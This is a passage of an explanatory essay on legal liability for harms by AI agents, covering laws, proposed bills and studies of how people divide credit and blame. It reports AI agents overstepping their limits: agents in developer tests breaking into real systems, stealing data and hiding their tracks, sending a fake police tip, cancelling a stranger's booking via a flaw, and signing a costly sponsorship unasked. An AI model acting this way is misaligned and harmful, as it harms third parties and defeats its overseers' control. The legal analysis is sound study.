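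The user will often be unable to prove any of this, because the developer holds the instructions and the records. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill, would partly help. It would require consumer agents to have the user's documented authorisation, limited in scope and revocable by the user, and to keep records of what they did. Those records could show that the user had asked for the cheapest kettle, but to recover the $6, the user would also need to see the developer's instructions to the agent.

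## Harms that nobody intended, and laws written to assign them

Agency law works best when somebody asked for something, such as a kettle or a shortlist of job applicants. It is less helpful when an AI agent does something that neither the user nor the developer wanted and that would be a crime if a person did it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). When a machine causes harm, people usually blame its maker for building it badly or its operator for using it badly, assuming that this person knew roughly what the machine would do and could have made it behave differently. But a machine that keeps learning can end up following rules that its maker didn't write and its operator hasn't seen. Matthias argued that neither of them then has enough control to deserve the blame. The machine can't deserve it either,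 so there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no one meets the conditions for being responsible for the harm.

Still, somebody chose to build the machine and somebody chose to switch it on, knowing that they could not fully predict it. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite, but is still to blame when it bites one. This objection closes much of the gap, especially now that developers publish warnings about their own models, but not all of it. If the risk looked tiny and the benefits large, releasing the machine may have been sensible, and someone can get hurt even though nobody behaved badly.

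The law can deal with that case when the only question is who pays. Strict liability already makes blasting firms pay even when they don't deserve blame, and a legislature could treat AI developers the same way. Criminal law is less flexible, because it would be unjust to imprison someone who behaved sensibly.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, show how the gap can also appear in copyright law. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several smaller agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user didn't ask for the copying, didn't know about it and had no practical way to supervise it, so neither direct nor secondary liability fits well. The developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. *Cox* made contributory liability even harder to prove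 a month after the article appeared in February 2026. A court in Munich might find the case easier, since the judges there asked who controlled the copying and were willing to say that the developer did.

Mukherjee and Chang would fill the gap by using the system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. How steadily it pursued a goal would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. The safety features are the most convincing evidence, because people at the developer chose them. An agent's persistence is much weaker evidence of whether anyone at the company wanted what it did.

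### Break-ins during testing

The clearest examples of harm without intent come from developers' own tests in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. The evaluation group METR later investigated, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises its findings. More than 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had carried out the attack. The agents tried to steal data and hide their tracks, according to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

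Hugging Face was one of several victims. In September the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data belonging to the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

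Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company wrote that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

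In most disputes over AI, the developer can blame a customer who gave the instruction or a business that set the system up badly. Here the developer was also the deployer and the user. The victims had no contract with it and had not chosen to use its models. If anyone was responsible, it was the developer, so the only question is whether it had broken the law.

The legal consequences have been slight. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Force did not specify what would happen to companies that failed to comply.

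### Why the hacking law does not fit

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that it may be too narrow to cover these incidents, although security researchers have long complained that it is too broad. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time of the access the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to attack anyone, and the people running the tests seem to have learned about the break-ins afterwards. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that under the present statute, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge."

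Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports about OpenAI's agents would read "like a criminal indictment" if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known they had no permission, so a court could convict them and might attribute their knowledge to the company. An AI agent has no state of mind that criminal law recognises, so it has no guilt that could pass to anyone else.

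Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks this excuse no longer works, because only the first company whose agents did this could say it did not know they were capable of it. Any company whose agents do it now, Kajunju argues, is acting knowingly. But several break-ins happened before anyone had announced one. The Medicare breach came a month before OpenAI's first disclosure, and Anthropic found its incidents by going back through old test runs. More importantly, knowing that something may well happen again is different from knowing about a particular break-in. A car company knows that some of its cars will kill people this year, but that does not make it guilty of murder. Kajunju's argument is much stronger as a reason to call the next incident careless, or even reckless.

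### How much negligence covers

Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might behave in ways that would put a person in prison, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for how their systems behave and for catastrophic risks.

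Members of the Trump administration are more confident in existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability laws to new rules. Ohm supports part of this view. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he praises the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and mentions state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices as possible routes.

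Negligence is the most useful of these old principles because it doesn't require intent. A company that leaves a gate open is liable for the bull that gets out, even though it never wanted the bull on the road. Both sets of test incidents include facts that a claimant could use to argue negligence. Connecting a test to the real internet by mistake is ordinary human error, and a company whose agents exchange 70,000 messages and files on a board it doesn't know about will have to explain why nobody was watching. If these break-ins had injured people or destroyed property, someone could have been liable.

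Negligence law leaves at least two gaps, the first of which is accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Suppose a developer isolates its agents as well as anyone knows how and tests them 100,000 times without an escape, but they later get out and disable a hospital's computers. If a jury finds that the developer was careful, the hospital bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents cannot remove the risk to third parties.

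The second gap is that American courts usually refuse to award negligence damages to a stranger who suffers only financial loss. A company that spends $300,000 checking whether an intruder copied its files may therefore have no negligence claim if the intruder damaged nothing. The hacking statute lets some victims recover costs like these, but it requires intent.

There is also little guidance on how careful an AI developer has to be. Eastland reports that few precedents exist, and that responsibility is harder to determine because the developer and the user both shape a model's behaviour. Ohm does not think the common law is enough alone. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested Congress let people sue AI developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, and impose strict liability on both when a cyber incident causes death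 or serious injury.

Pearson (2026) argues in an Arizona State law journal that AI is so complex and unpredictable that its end users should have a "negligence shield" limiting their liability. This is appealing for users who could not have known what an agent would do, but ordinary negligence law already protects them. A full shield would also protect users who ignored obvious warnings, and would leave more of their victims uncompensated unless somebody else had to pay.

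### New laws and proposals

The five measures below respond most directly to the argument that the AI acted by itself. California has enacted one of them, and the other four are proposals. The EU's new product liability directive and the AI LEAD Act are also relevant.

| Measure | Who is liable | Standard | Whether the user's instructions matter | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
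| California's AB 316 | Nobody new, but it binds any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the existing claim requires | Yes, as evidence of who was at fault | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking | Roughly, missing safeguards for developers and recklessness for operators | Yes, for the operator's liability | Senate proposal |
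| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability even with reasonable care | Possibly, in deciding what caused the harm | House discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Probably, since an action the user asked for may not count as unintended | Senate discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models, for catastrophic harm | Strict liability | No | Template for state legislatures |

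AB 316 is the most modest. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, explains that it prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in its own right. A landlord whose heating agent floods the flat next door cannot defeat the claim just by saying that the agent acted autonomously. The landlord can still argue to a jury that the flood was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the developer was more to blame. The distinction between autonomy and unforeseeability is a fine one, because an agent's autonomy is often the main reason its user could not have foreseen the harm.

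Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose amending the hacking law. According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers and operators could face criminal penalties and civil claims, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

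The proposal clearly covers the test incidents, because a company testing its models' hacking skills could hardly deny knowing that they have some, and it would count as both developer and operator. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and American criminal law seldom punishes ordinary carelessness with prison. Hawley described a higher standard of fault to the Senate hearing, making a product "in a reckless kind of way", and Roll Call likewise describes liability for reckless design. The choice of standard could determine whether a careless engineer's employer faces a lawsuit or a prosecution.

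The proposal also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the fake police tip. Reports disagree about whether it has been introduced. LaCasse wrote on 2 October that the senators had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, had described it as introduced the day before.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft on 7 October. The initials stand for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (Targeted News Service). Stanciuc writes that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which would close the first of the two gaps in negligence. Wu (2026) emphasises in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would let third parties sue more easily. They are the right people to favour, since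 they never had a chance to read the developer's warnings or decline its terms.

The SAFE AI Act is a much broader draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

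The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, has gone furthest in excusing users. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would treat the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, in a training run. It also applies only to catastrophes, which it defines as any of the following:

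- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Under the bill, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. If one frontier developer had trained the model and another had retrained it, victims could collect the full damages from either. The bill would exempt users, deployers and universities from this liability, and would cancel contracts that make them repay the developer. The Future of Life Institute argues in a summary that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

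The bill exempts even users who intend harm. Suppose a man tricks a chatbot into helping him make a weapon that kills 150 people. If a court found that the model had caused the deaths, the developer would be strictly liable under the bill. The man would not be, although he could still face a murder charge and ordinary lawsuits. It makes some sense to pursue the party that can pay, but the bill does not specify how much a model has to contribute before it counts as a cause, and that would largely decide a case like this one.

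The bill is also unclear about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. The general rule has neither limit, and the bill doesn't specify which rule applies to a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

None of the publicly known test incidents seems to have come near the bill's thresholds. The bill is a precaution against a disaster that has not happened, and it would not help Hugging Face or a stranger on a gym's waiting list.

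### What the agent was doing at the time

These measures mostly decide in advance whether the developer or the user pays. Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes that courts instead look at how the user and the system were working together when the harm occurred, and distinguishes three types of interaction.

In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a calculator or a text editor, and ordinary product law applies.

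In collaborative planning, the user usually sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares this user to a plumber's customer, who is not normally liable for the plumber's methods. Sometimes the system instead recommends something and the person carries it out, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed citations that a chatbot had invented. A professional in that position has to check the advice, but Yao would shift some blame to a developer whose system presented guesses as facts.

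In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that the user never had. Yao compares this to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the employer's business for one's own purposes. The user is no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for designing a system that could depart from the user's goals without checking with the user.

To decide which type applies, Yao would examine the log of the particular step that did the damage, and ask four questions.

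1. Had the user set an overall goal?
2. Did the agent's recorded sub-goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party?

A harmful step that served the user's goal counts as collaborative planning, even if the user would never have approved it. It counts as drift only if nothing in the log connects the step to that goal, or if the agent adopted a new goal of its own. Whether the user would have approved the step does, however, show whether the agent should have stopped for confirmation.

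Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent in early 2026 to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to what he wanted, so this was collaborative planning. Yao would not treat a general request for meetings as permission for a five-figure commitment, and would hold responsible the companies that let the agent make one without a spending limit or a request for approval. Heyneman would bear more of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

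An incident can also change type partway through. The operator of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer had told it to find bugs, submit code and write a blog, which was collaborative planning. On Yao's analysis, the agent moved towards drift when it responded to a rejection with a personal attack, and publishing the attack raised the separate question of why the software had not asked first.

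This approach has the advantage of judging single actions and relying on records. If the company that controls the logs has lost them or kept only the parts that favour it, Yao would let the court assume that the missing records count against it. The comparison with contractors is weaker. A customer whose plumber floods the flat below escapes liability partly because the neighbour can sue the plumber. An AI agent has no money, so under Yao's approach the neighbour has to sue the developer, which may have been as careful as the customer. Gervais and Nay start from the same fact, that the user let the agent choose the means, but conclude that the user should be responsible for the results. Their view suits a business that delegates to save wages, while Yao's is fairer to a person who could not limit what the agent did.

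Drift may also be rare. When agents do harm, they are usually pursuing something their user asked for, and a log will often contain steps leading back to the request. The three types are also little help with OpenAI's escaped agents, because they divide responsibility between a user and a developer, and OpenAI was both.

### Who would pay for the gym cancellation

Andrew Bird's agent cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list, probably to get Bird into the class. Under Yao's rules, this is collaborative planning whether Bird asked to move up the list before or after the cancellation. The cancellation affected a third party and could not be undone, so the agent should have asked first. Existing law would protect the stranger less. The incident happened in Australia, but suppose it had happened in California and the stranger had found out and sued Bird, the maker of the OpenClaw software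 and Anthropic.

A negligence claim would probably fail against all three because the stranger suffered no injury or property damage, only the loss of a place in a queue and perhaps the price of another class. To see who was careless, suppose the agent had instead removed someone from the waiting list for a hospital scan, and their illness had worsened during the delay.

Bird's position would then depend on the disputed order of events. If he asked only for an appointment, he used the software as intended, and in April 2026 few users would have expected it to remove another patient. If he first asked to go to the top of the list, he would look more careless, because he already knew that the agent had used a flaw to get round the booking limit, and there was no legitimate way to jump the queue. His attempt to reverse the cancellation would count in his favour but could not make up for earlier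 carelessness.

The claim against OpenClaw's maker would concern the missing approval step. The agent waited for Bird's permission before sending an email, so making it wait before cancelling somebody else's appointment does not sound technically difficult. Peter Steinberger replied that any software of this type could have done the same, but that helps him only if the whole industry was being careful. His better argument is that OpenClaw was free software that he did not control once Bird had installed it. Courts have little experience deciding how much care the developer of such software owes to strangers.

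Anthropic would find it hardest to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable, because it had warned of risky, unapproved actions before releasing the model. The patient would still have to show that Anthropic could reasonably have prevented the behaviour. A warning to users would be a weak defence against a claim by someone who never used the model. Anthropic would probably also argue that whoever connected the model to a booking system should have added the approval step.

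AB 316 would stop all three defendants from arguing in their defence that the agent acted by itself. Bird used the AI, Anthropic developed the model, and OpenClaw's maker built the software that turned the model into an agent. They could still blame one another, and the jury would divide the fault between them. AB 316 would change nothing in the original gym case, because it removes a defence without creating a claim, and the stranger had no claim.

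The CLAIM Act draft could matter more, because if Congress passed a law like it, the patient would not have to prove that any developer had been careless. Bird would probably not be a target, since the draft is about developers, but ordinary negligence law would still apply to him. His request could become the developers' main defence, because they might argue that a user who asks to jump a queue has caused what follows. The gym stranger would benefit only if the final law covered losses as small and intangible as a place in a class.

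Such a law would also have to define who an agent's developer is. Anthropic trained the model that cancelled the booking, and Steinberger's software gave it the means to do so. A definition that covered only the model's developer would leave out the makers of the agent software, who are best placed to add an approval step. But if only they were covered, the patient might be left with a claim against a volunteer project that cannot pay.

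## How people outside the courts divide credit and blame

If the hospital patient's claim against Bird and the two developers reached a jury, the jurors would have no formula for dividing the fault and would rely largely on their own sense of who deserved what. A manager does the same when deciding whether an employee should get a bonus or a warning for a report written with a chatbot. Psychologists have started to measure these judgments, usually by giving people a short invented story, called a vignette, and asking how much credit or blame each character deserves.

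### The credit–blame asymmetry

People usually earn credit through effort, skill or creativity, but they can be blamed just for being careless. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that using AI therefore reduces people's credit for good results more than their blame for bad ones.

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a leaflet on caring for a wound, glances at it and hands out 500 copies. Her colleagues may credit the chatbot if the leaflet is excellent, but they will ask why she didn't read it properly if it recommends the wrong dressing, even though she did the same small amount of work either way. Copyright law can similarly leave a user liable for an AI-generated image without giving them ownership of it.

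Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, expect the asymmetry to create an "achievement gap", in which AI helps produce useful things that nobody can claim as an achievement. They also think the asymmetry could discourage people from using AI, or from admitting that they used it. Hiding AI use seems worse for an employer than avoiding it, because a manager who doesn't know that a chatbot drafted a safety manual has less reason to check it for invented facts.

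### Robin's blog post

Earp and colleagues tested the claim on 1,802 people: 463 in the United States, 448 in the United Kingdom, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin writes the post without AI, uses a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or uses a personalised model given extra training on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to contain either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit for the helpful post, or blame for the harmful one, from 0 to 100.

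The table shows how many points the average rating moved compared with the version without AI. Differences in brackets are small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7 | (−7.2) | (+5.5) | (+2.7) |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | (−4.2) | +11.4 | +13.2 |
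| China | −11.8 | (−6.7) | (−3.1) | (+2.2) |

Singapore is missing because a programming error showed its no-AI groups information about language models before they answered.

Psychologists often express such differences in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For using a standard model, Robin lost 0.96 standard deviations of credit in the United States, 0.74 in the United Kingdom and 0.59 in China.

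Personalisation restored much of that credit. Compared with the standard model, Robin gained 17.6 points in both the United States and Singapore (0.68 standard deviations in each) and 14.3 in the United Kingdom (0.58). The gain in China was only 5.1 points (0.26), which could be due to chance. A British participant reasoned that if the AI had learned from Robin's work, Robin could "take a lot of credit for the output". The researchers conclude that Robin earned about as much credit with the personalised model as without AI. This slightly overstates the result, since average credit was lower with the personalised model in all three countries and the difference in China only narrowly missed statistical significance.

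Using AI did not significantly reduce Robin's blame anywhere. The researchers had not expected British participants to blame Robin more for using either model, but they did, by 0.67 standard deviations for the standard one and 0.78 for the personalised one. Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points (0.34 standard deviations) more for the personalised model than for the standard one, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for people's experience with AI and attitudes to technology. Some participants may have assumed that the disinformation came from Robin's earlier writing.

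The evidence on credit is fairly strong, because using a standard model lowered credit in all three countries with a comparison group. The evidence on blame is narrower, because Robin only skims the post in every version. The experiment therefore can't show how people would judge a user who checked thoroughly and still missed an error. Participants also gave more blame than credit even when Robin used no AI, so AI does not create the whole gap. The researchers are wary of comparing the two ratings directly because they come from different scales.

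### Henry Brown and the bank

In March 2026, Carro and Lagnado published five experiments with British and American participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They studied only harm, but they varied how much the user did. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

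The first 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. Their ratings for causing the losses were similar, at 80 and 42.

The researchers then gave each of about 160 people one of three versions. When Brown ordered the hack, people rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When he asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated his blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. In the last version, Brown told the AI only that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided both to get money and to steal it. The ratings were almost the same, at 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI.

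Blame for Brown therefore fell by 37 points when he stopped choosing the means, but hardly at all when he stopped giving instructions. Participants seem to have cared much more about whether he chose the crime than about how much he did. It is still odd that he scored 49 when he had asked for nothing. Perhaps participants wanted to blame a person, and he was the only one in the story.

Another 160 people read versions with the roles swapped, in which the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. The researchers could then compare how people judged a human and an AI for the same act.

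| Act | Blame if a human did it | Blame if the AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carrying out the ordered hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asking only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Choosing to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

The human received 20 to 40 points more in every row. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to refuse, so its obedience seems less like a choice. But people blamed an AI that chose to hack more than they blamed a man who had asked only for money, although they blamed a man who chose to hack even more.

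The next experiment, with 159 people, added the developer. In one version of the story, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system to beat competitors even though its own tests had revealed the danger. Participants gave Brown 88 for blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In another version, the AI chose the hack, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI ran. Participants gave the developer 82, the AI 68 and Brown 36.

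Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring its tests and for testing too little. They rated its ability to foresee the hack much higher when it had tested (81) than when it had tested too little (62). If jurors think the same way, a developer will gain little by avoiding tests so that it can later claim ignorance.

Brown's blame score of 36 is 13 points below the 50 he received for the same request when the story had no developer. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.044, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Adding a developer did not lower his blame when he ordered the hack. A careless developer may therefore reduce the user's blame, but only if the user did not choose the harmful act.

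The drop is suggestive at best. It comes from comparing two experiments whose stories also differed in other ways: the earlier one included Brown's political campaign, and the later one his shopping trip. The drop is only 9 points when compared with the first 50 participants, who read about neither, and that could easily be chance. The AI's blame also fell a little when the developer appeared, and the researchers could not show that Brown's had fallen by more.

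The last experiment makes the developer's role even less certain. About 160 people read that the AI consisted of two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an agent tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the hack, Brown's blame was only 28, although the story introduced no other person. Participants may simply blame a user less when there are more candidates to blame. They rated the agent tool's blame at 79 and the language model's at 70, but they were rating the software, not the companies behind it.

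Andreas Matthias argued that there might be a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame. Carro and Lagnado believe their results count against this gap because people remained willing to blame a human, but people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

### Assistants that get the credit

The credit a user loses may go to the machine. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn of danger by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible for what happened.

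| Outcome | Effect of an active assistant on the driver's rating | Effect on the assistant's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashed | −28 | +47 |
| The driver avoided a crash | −43 | +137 |

Participants rated an active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the car hit something. They considered it about as responsible as the driver for avoiding the crash, but 68 points less responsible than the driver when there was one. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated.

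Another 194 people read about a crash in a car whose warning system did not use AI. Whether that system was active did not significantly affect how they rated anyone. Both groups described the systems as tools, so people evidently give an AI system some of the responsibility even when they call it a tool. Bahrami suggests in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame one.

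These results only partly fit the credit–blame asymmetry. The driver lost more credit than blame, as the theory predicts, but did lose some blame, whereas Robin lost none. This may be because the driver's assistant was meant to help watch the road, so a crash was partly its failure, while nobody had asked Robin's model to check the post before publication.

Other experiments give mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than humans. They also cite a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a person or company that made the same decision, and a 2025 healthcare study that found little difference. How people divide blame depends on the setting, so a result about bank hacking may not apply to a gym booking.

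### From ratings to verdicts

Vignettes are good at isolating the effect of one detail. If two groups read the same story except for one sentence, that sentence probably caused any large difference in their answers. A trial lawyer could use such results to decide what to emphasise. A user's lawyer would stress that the system chose the harmful act, while a developer's lawyer would look for any sign that the user had wanted it.

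They are much worse at predicting the percentages a jury would assign. A jury's shares have to add up to 100%, but participants rated each party separately. When the AI chose the hack, Brown, the AI and the developer received 187 points between them. A jury also can't assign a share to the AI, and the experiments don't show where its 68 points would go. If the jury ignored them, Brown would be 31% at fault and the developer 69%. Adding them all to the developer's share would lower Brown's to 19%, while adding them all to Brown's would raise it to 56%. Brown's share could therefore nearly triple depending only on how the jury treated the AI's points.

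Jurors also have to work out what happened. Participants were told that the AI had decided to hack "autonomously", but in a real case both sides would argue over the logs, just as people still argue over when Bird asked to move up the waiting list. Jurors hear the judge's instructions, discuss the case with one another and know that someone may have to pay. The Miami jury that put most of the fault on a Tesla driver knew that he had been pressing the accelerator, and that detail could outweigh any general attitude to AI.

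Another difference is that an assistant may earn credit outside court for every crash it prevents, while a jury hears only about the crash it failed to prevent.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had worked on the problem with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

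Alpöge contributed far more than the man who oversaw Claude's advance in August and mostly offered encouragement. He had planned since his student days to attempt the problem, and had tried to learn every technique that might help. He saw that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and steered Claude toward a similar setting for the full problem. From there, by his account, Claude far outpaced him and supplied steps that awed him. He credited Claude generously in his announcement, writing that it had amazed him, according to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). He also thanked a long list of colleagues and other mathematicians.

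Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof. Robin also published something without fully understanding it, but Alpöge was not careless, because he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein had run four checks by the next day and found no errors (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to the results). Automatic checking like this can protect a user from blame without increasing the user's creative contribution.

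Commentators have divided the credit in very different ways. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), credits AI alone. Rubinstein's title names Alpöge and Claude as equals. In *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) describes someone who solved the problem by using AI, which makes Claude sound like a tool. The headline in IT之家 mentions the company, the mathematician and the model. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude's assistance, but also calls the proof the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken humans.

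The Clay Mathematics Institute has to make a formal decision, because in 2000 it offered $1 million for a proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) credits Alpöge with announcing the proof but does not say who found it, and does not name Claude or Anthropic. The institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof before it decides on the prize, so some of the credit may go to the people who explain it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two rival companies' models.

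Credit could also go to earlier mathematicians. If a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else had already published, the institute can mention that person in the citation or recommend that they share the award. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this rule in September, after OpenAI announced that it had solved another prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The user imagined the prize going to two mathematicians whose research programme had led to the solution, because the institute could not give it to an AI. Alpöge likewise says his proof descends from an older argument by Sergei Stepanov.

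OpenAI said it would not claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and Alpöge has not said whether he will claim his. Bridson thinks mathematicians care less about the money than about fair recognition of their work. The division of credit between Alpöge and Claude matters less to Anthropic, which employs Alpöge and trained Claude.

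## What liability gives developers reason to do about alignment

Developers have a reason to prevent injuries they expect to pay for, so the share of blame a jury would give them also matters before anything goes wrong. Much of that prevention would be alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developer and users intend, within the limits they would accept. Economists' reasoning about how liability affects the care people take suggests roughly how much alignment work the law gives developers a financial reason to do.

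### What a precaution is worth

In 1947, Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known rule for judging carelessness. A tug's crew had retied the lines of a barge called the *Anna C* in New York harbour, and the barge later broke loose and sank with its cargo. The owner's attendant was not on board, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should bear part of the loss. Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* gives his rule as B < PL, meaning that a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L).

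Suppose a million people use an AI agent that tidies computer files. Each year it deletes something important for one user in 10,000, at a cost of $2,000 each time. The expected annual loss is 20 cents per user, or $200,000 for all users. If a $50,000 change to the agent's training would halve the number of deletions, it would save $100,000 a year, and the developer would be careless not to make it. A user who spent an hour a year checking the agent's work would save an average of 20 cents at most, which isn't worth the time.

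Developers can use the formula too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects them to argue that the benefits of AI agents are so great that even large risks are small by comparison. But B is the burden of the particular precaution the developer skipped, and a developer can usually take that precaution and still sell the agent. The benefits of having agents at all would count only if preventing the harm required not releasing the agent.

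### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Accidents involving agents usually depend on what several parties do. The user decides what to ask for, a deployer may choose which accounts to connect, and the developer trains the model. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and generally want that party to pay for the harm. If several parties can each help prevent it, each should expect to pay something. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party with no exposure to liability will invest too little in prevention.

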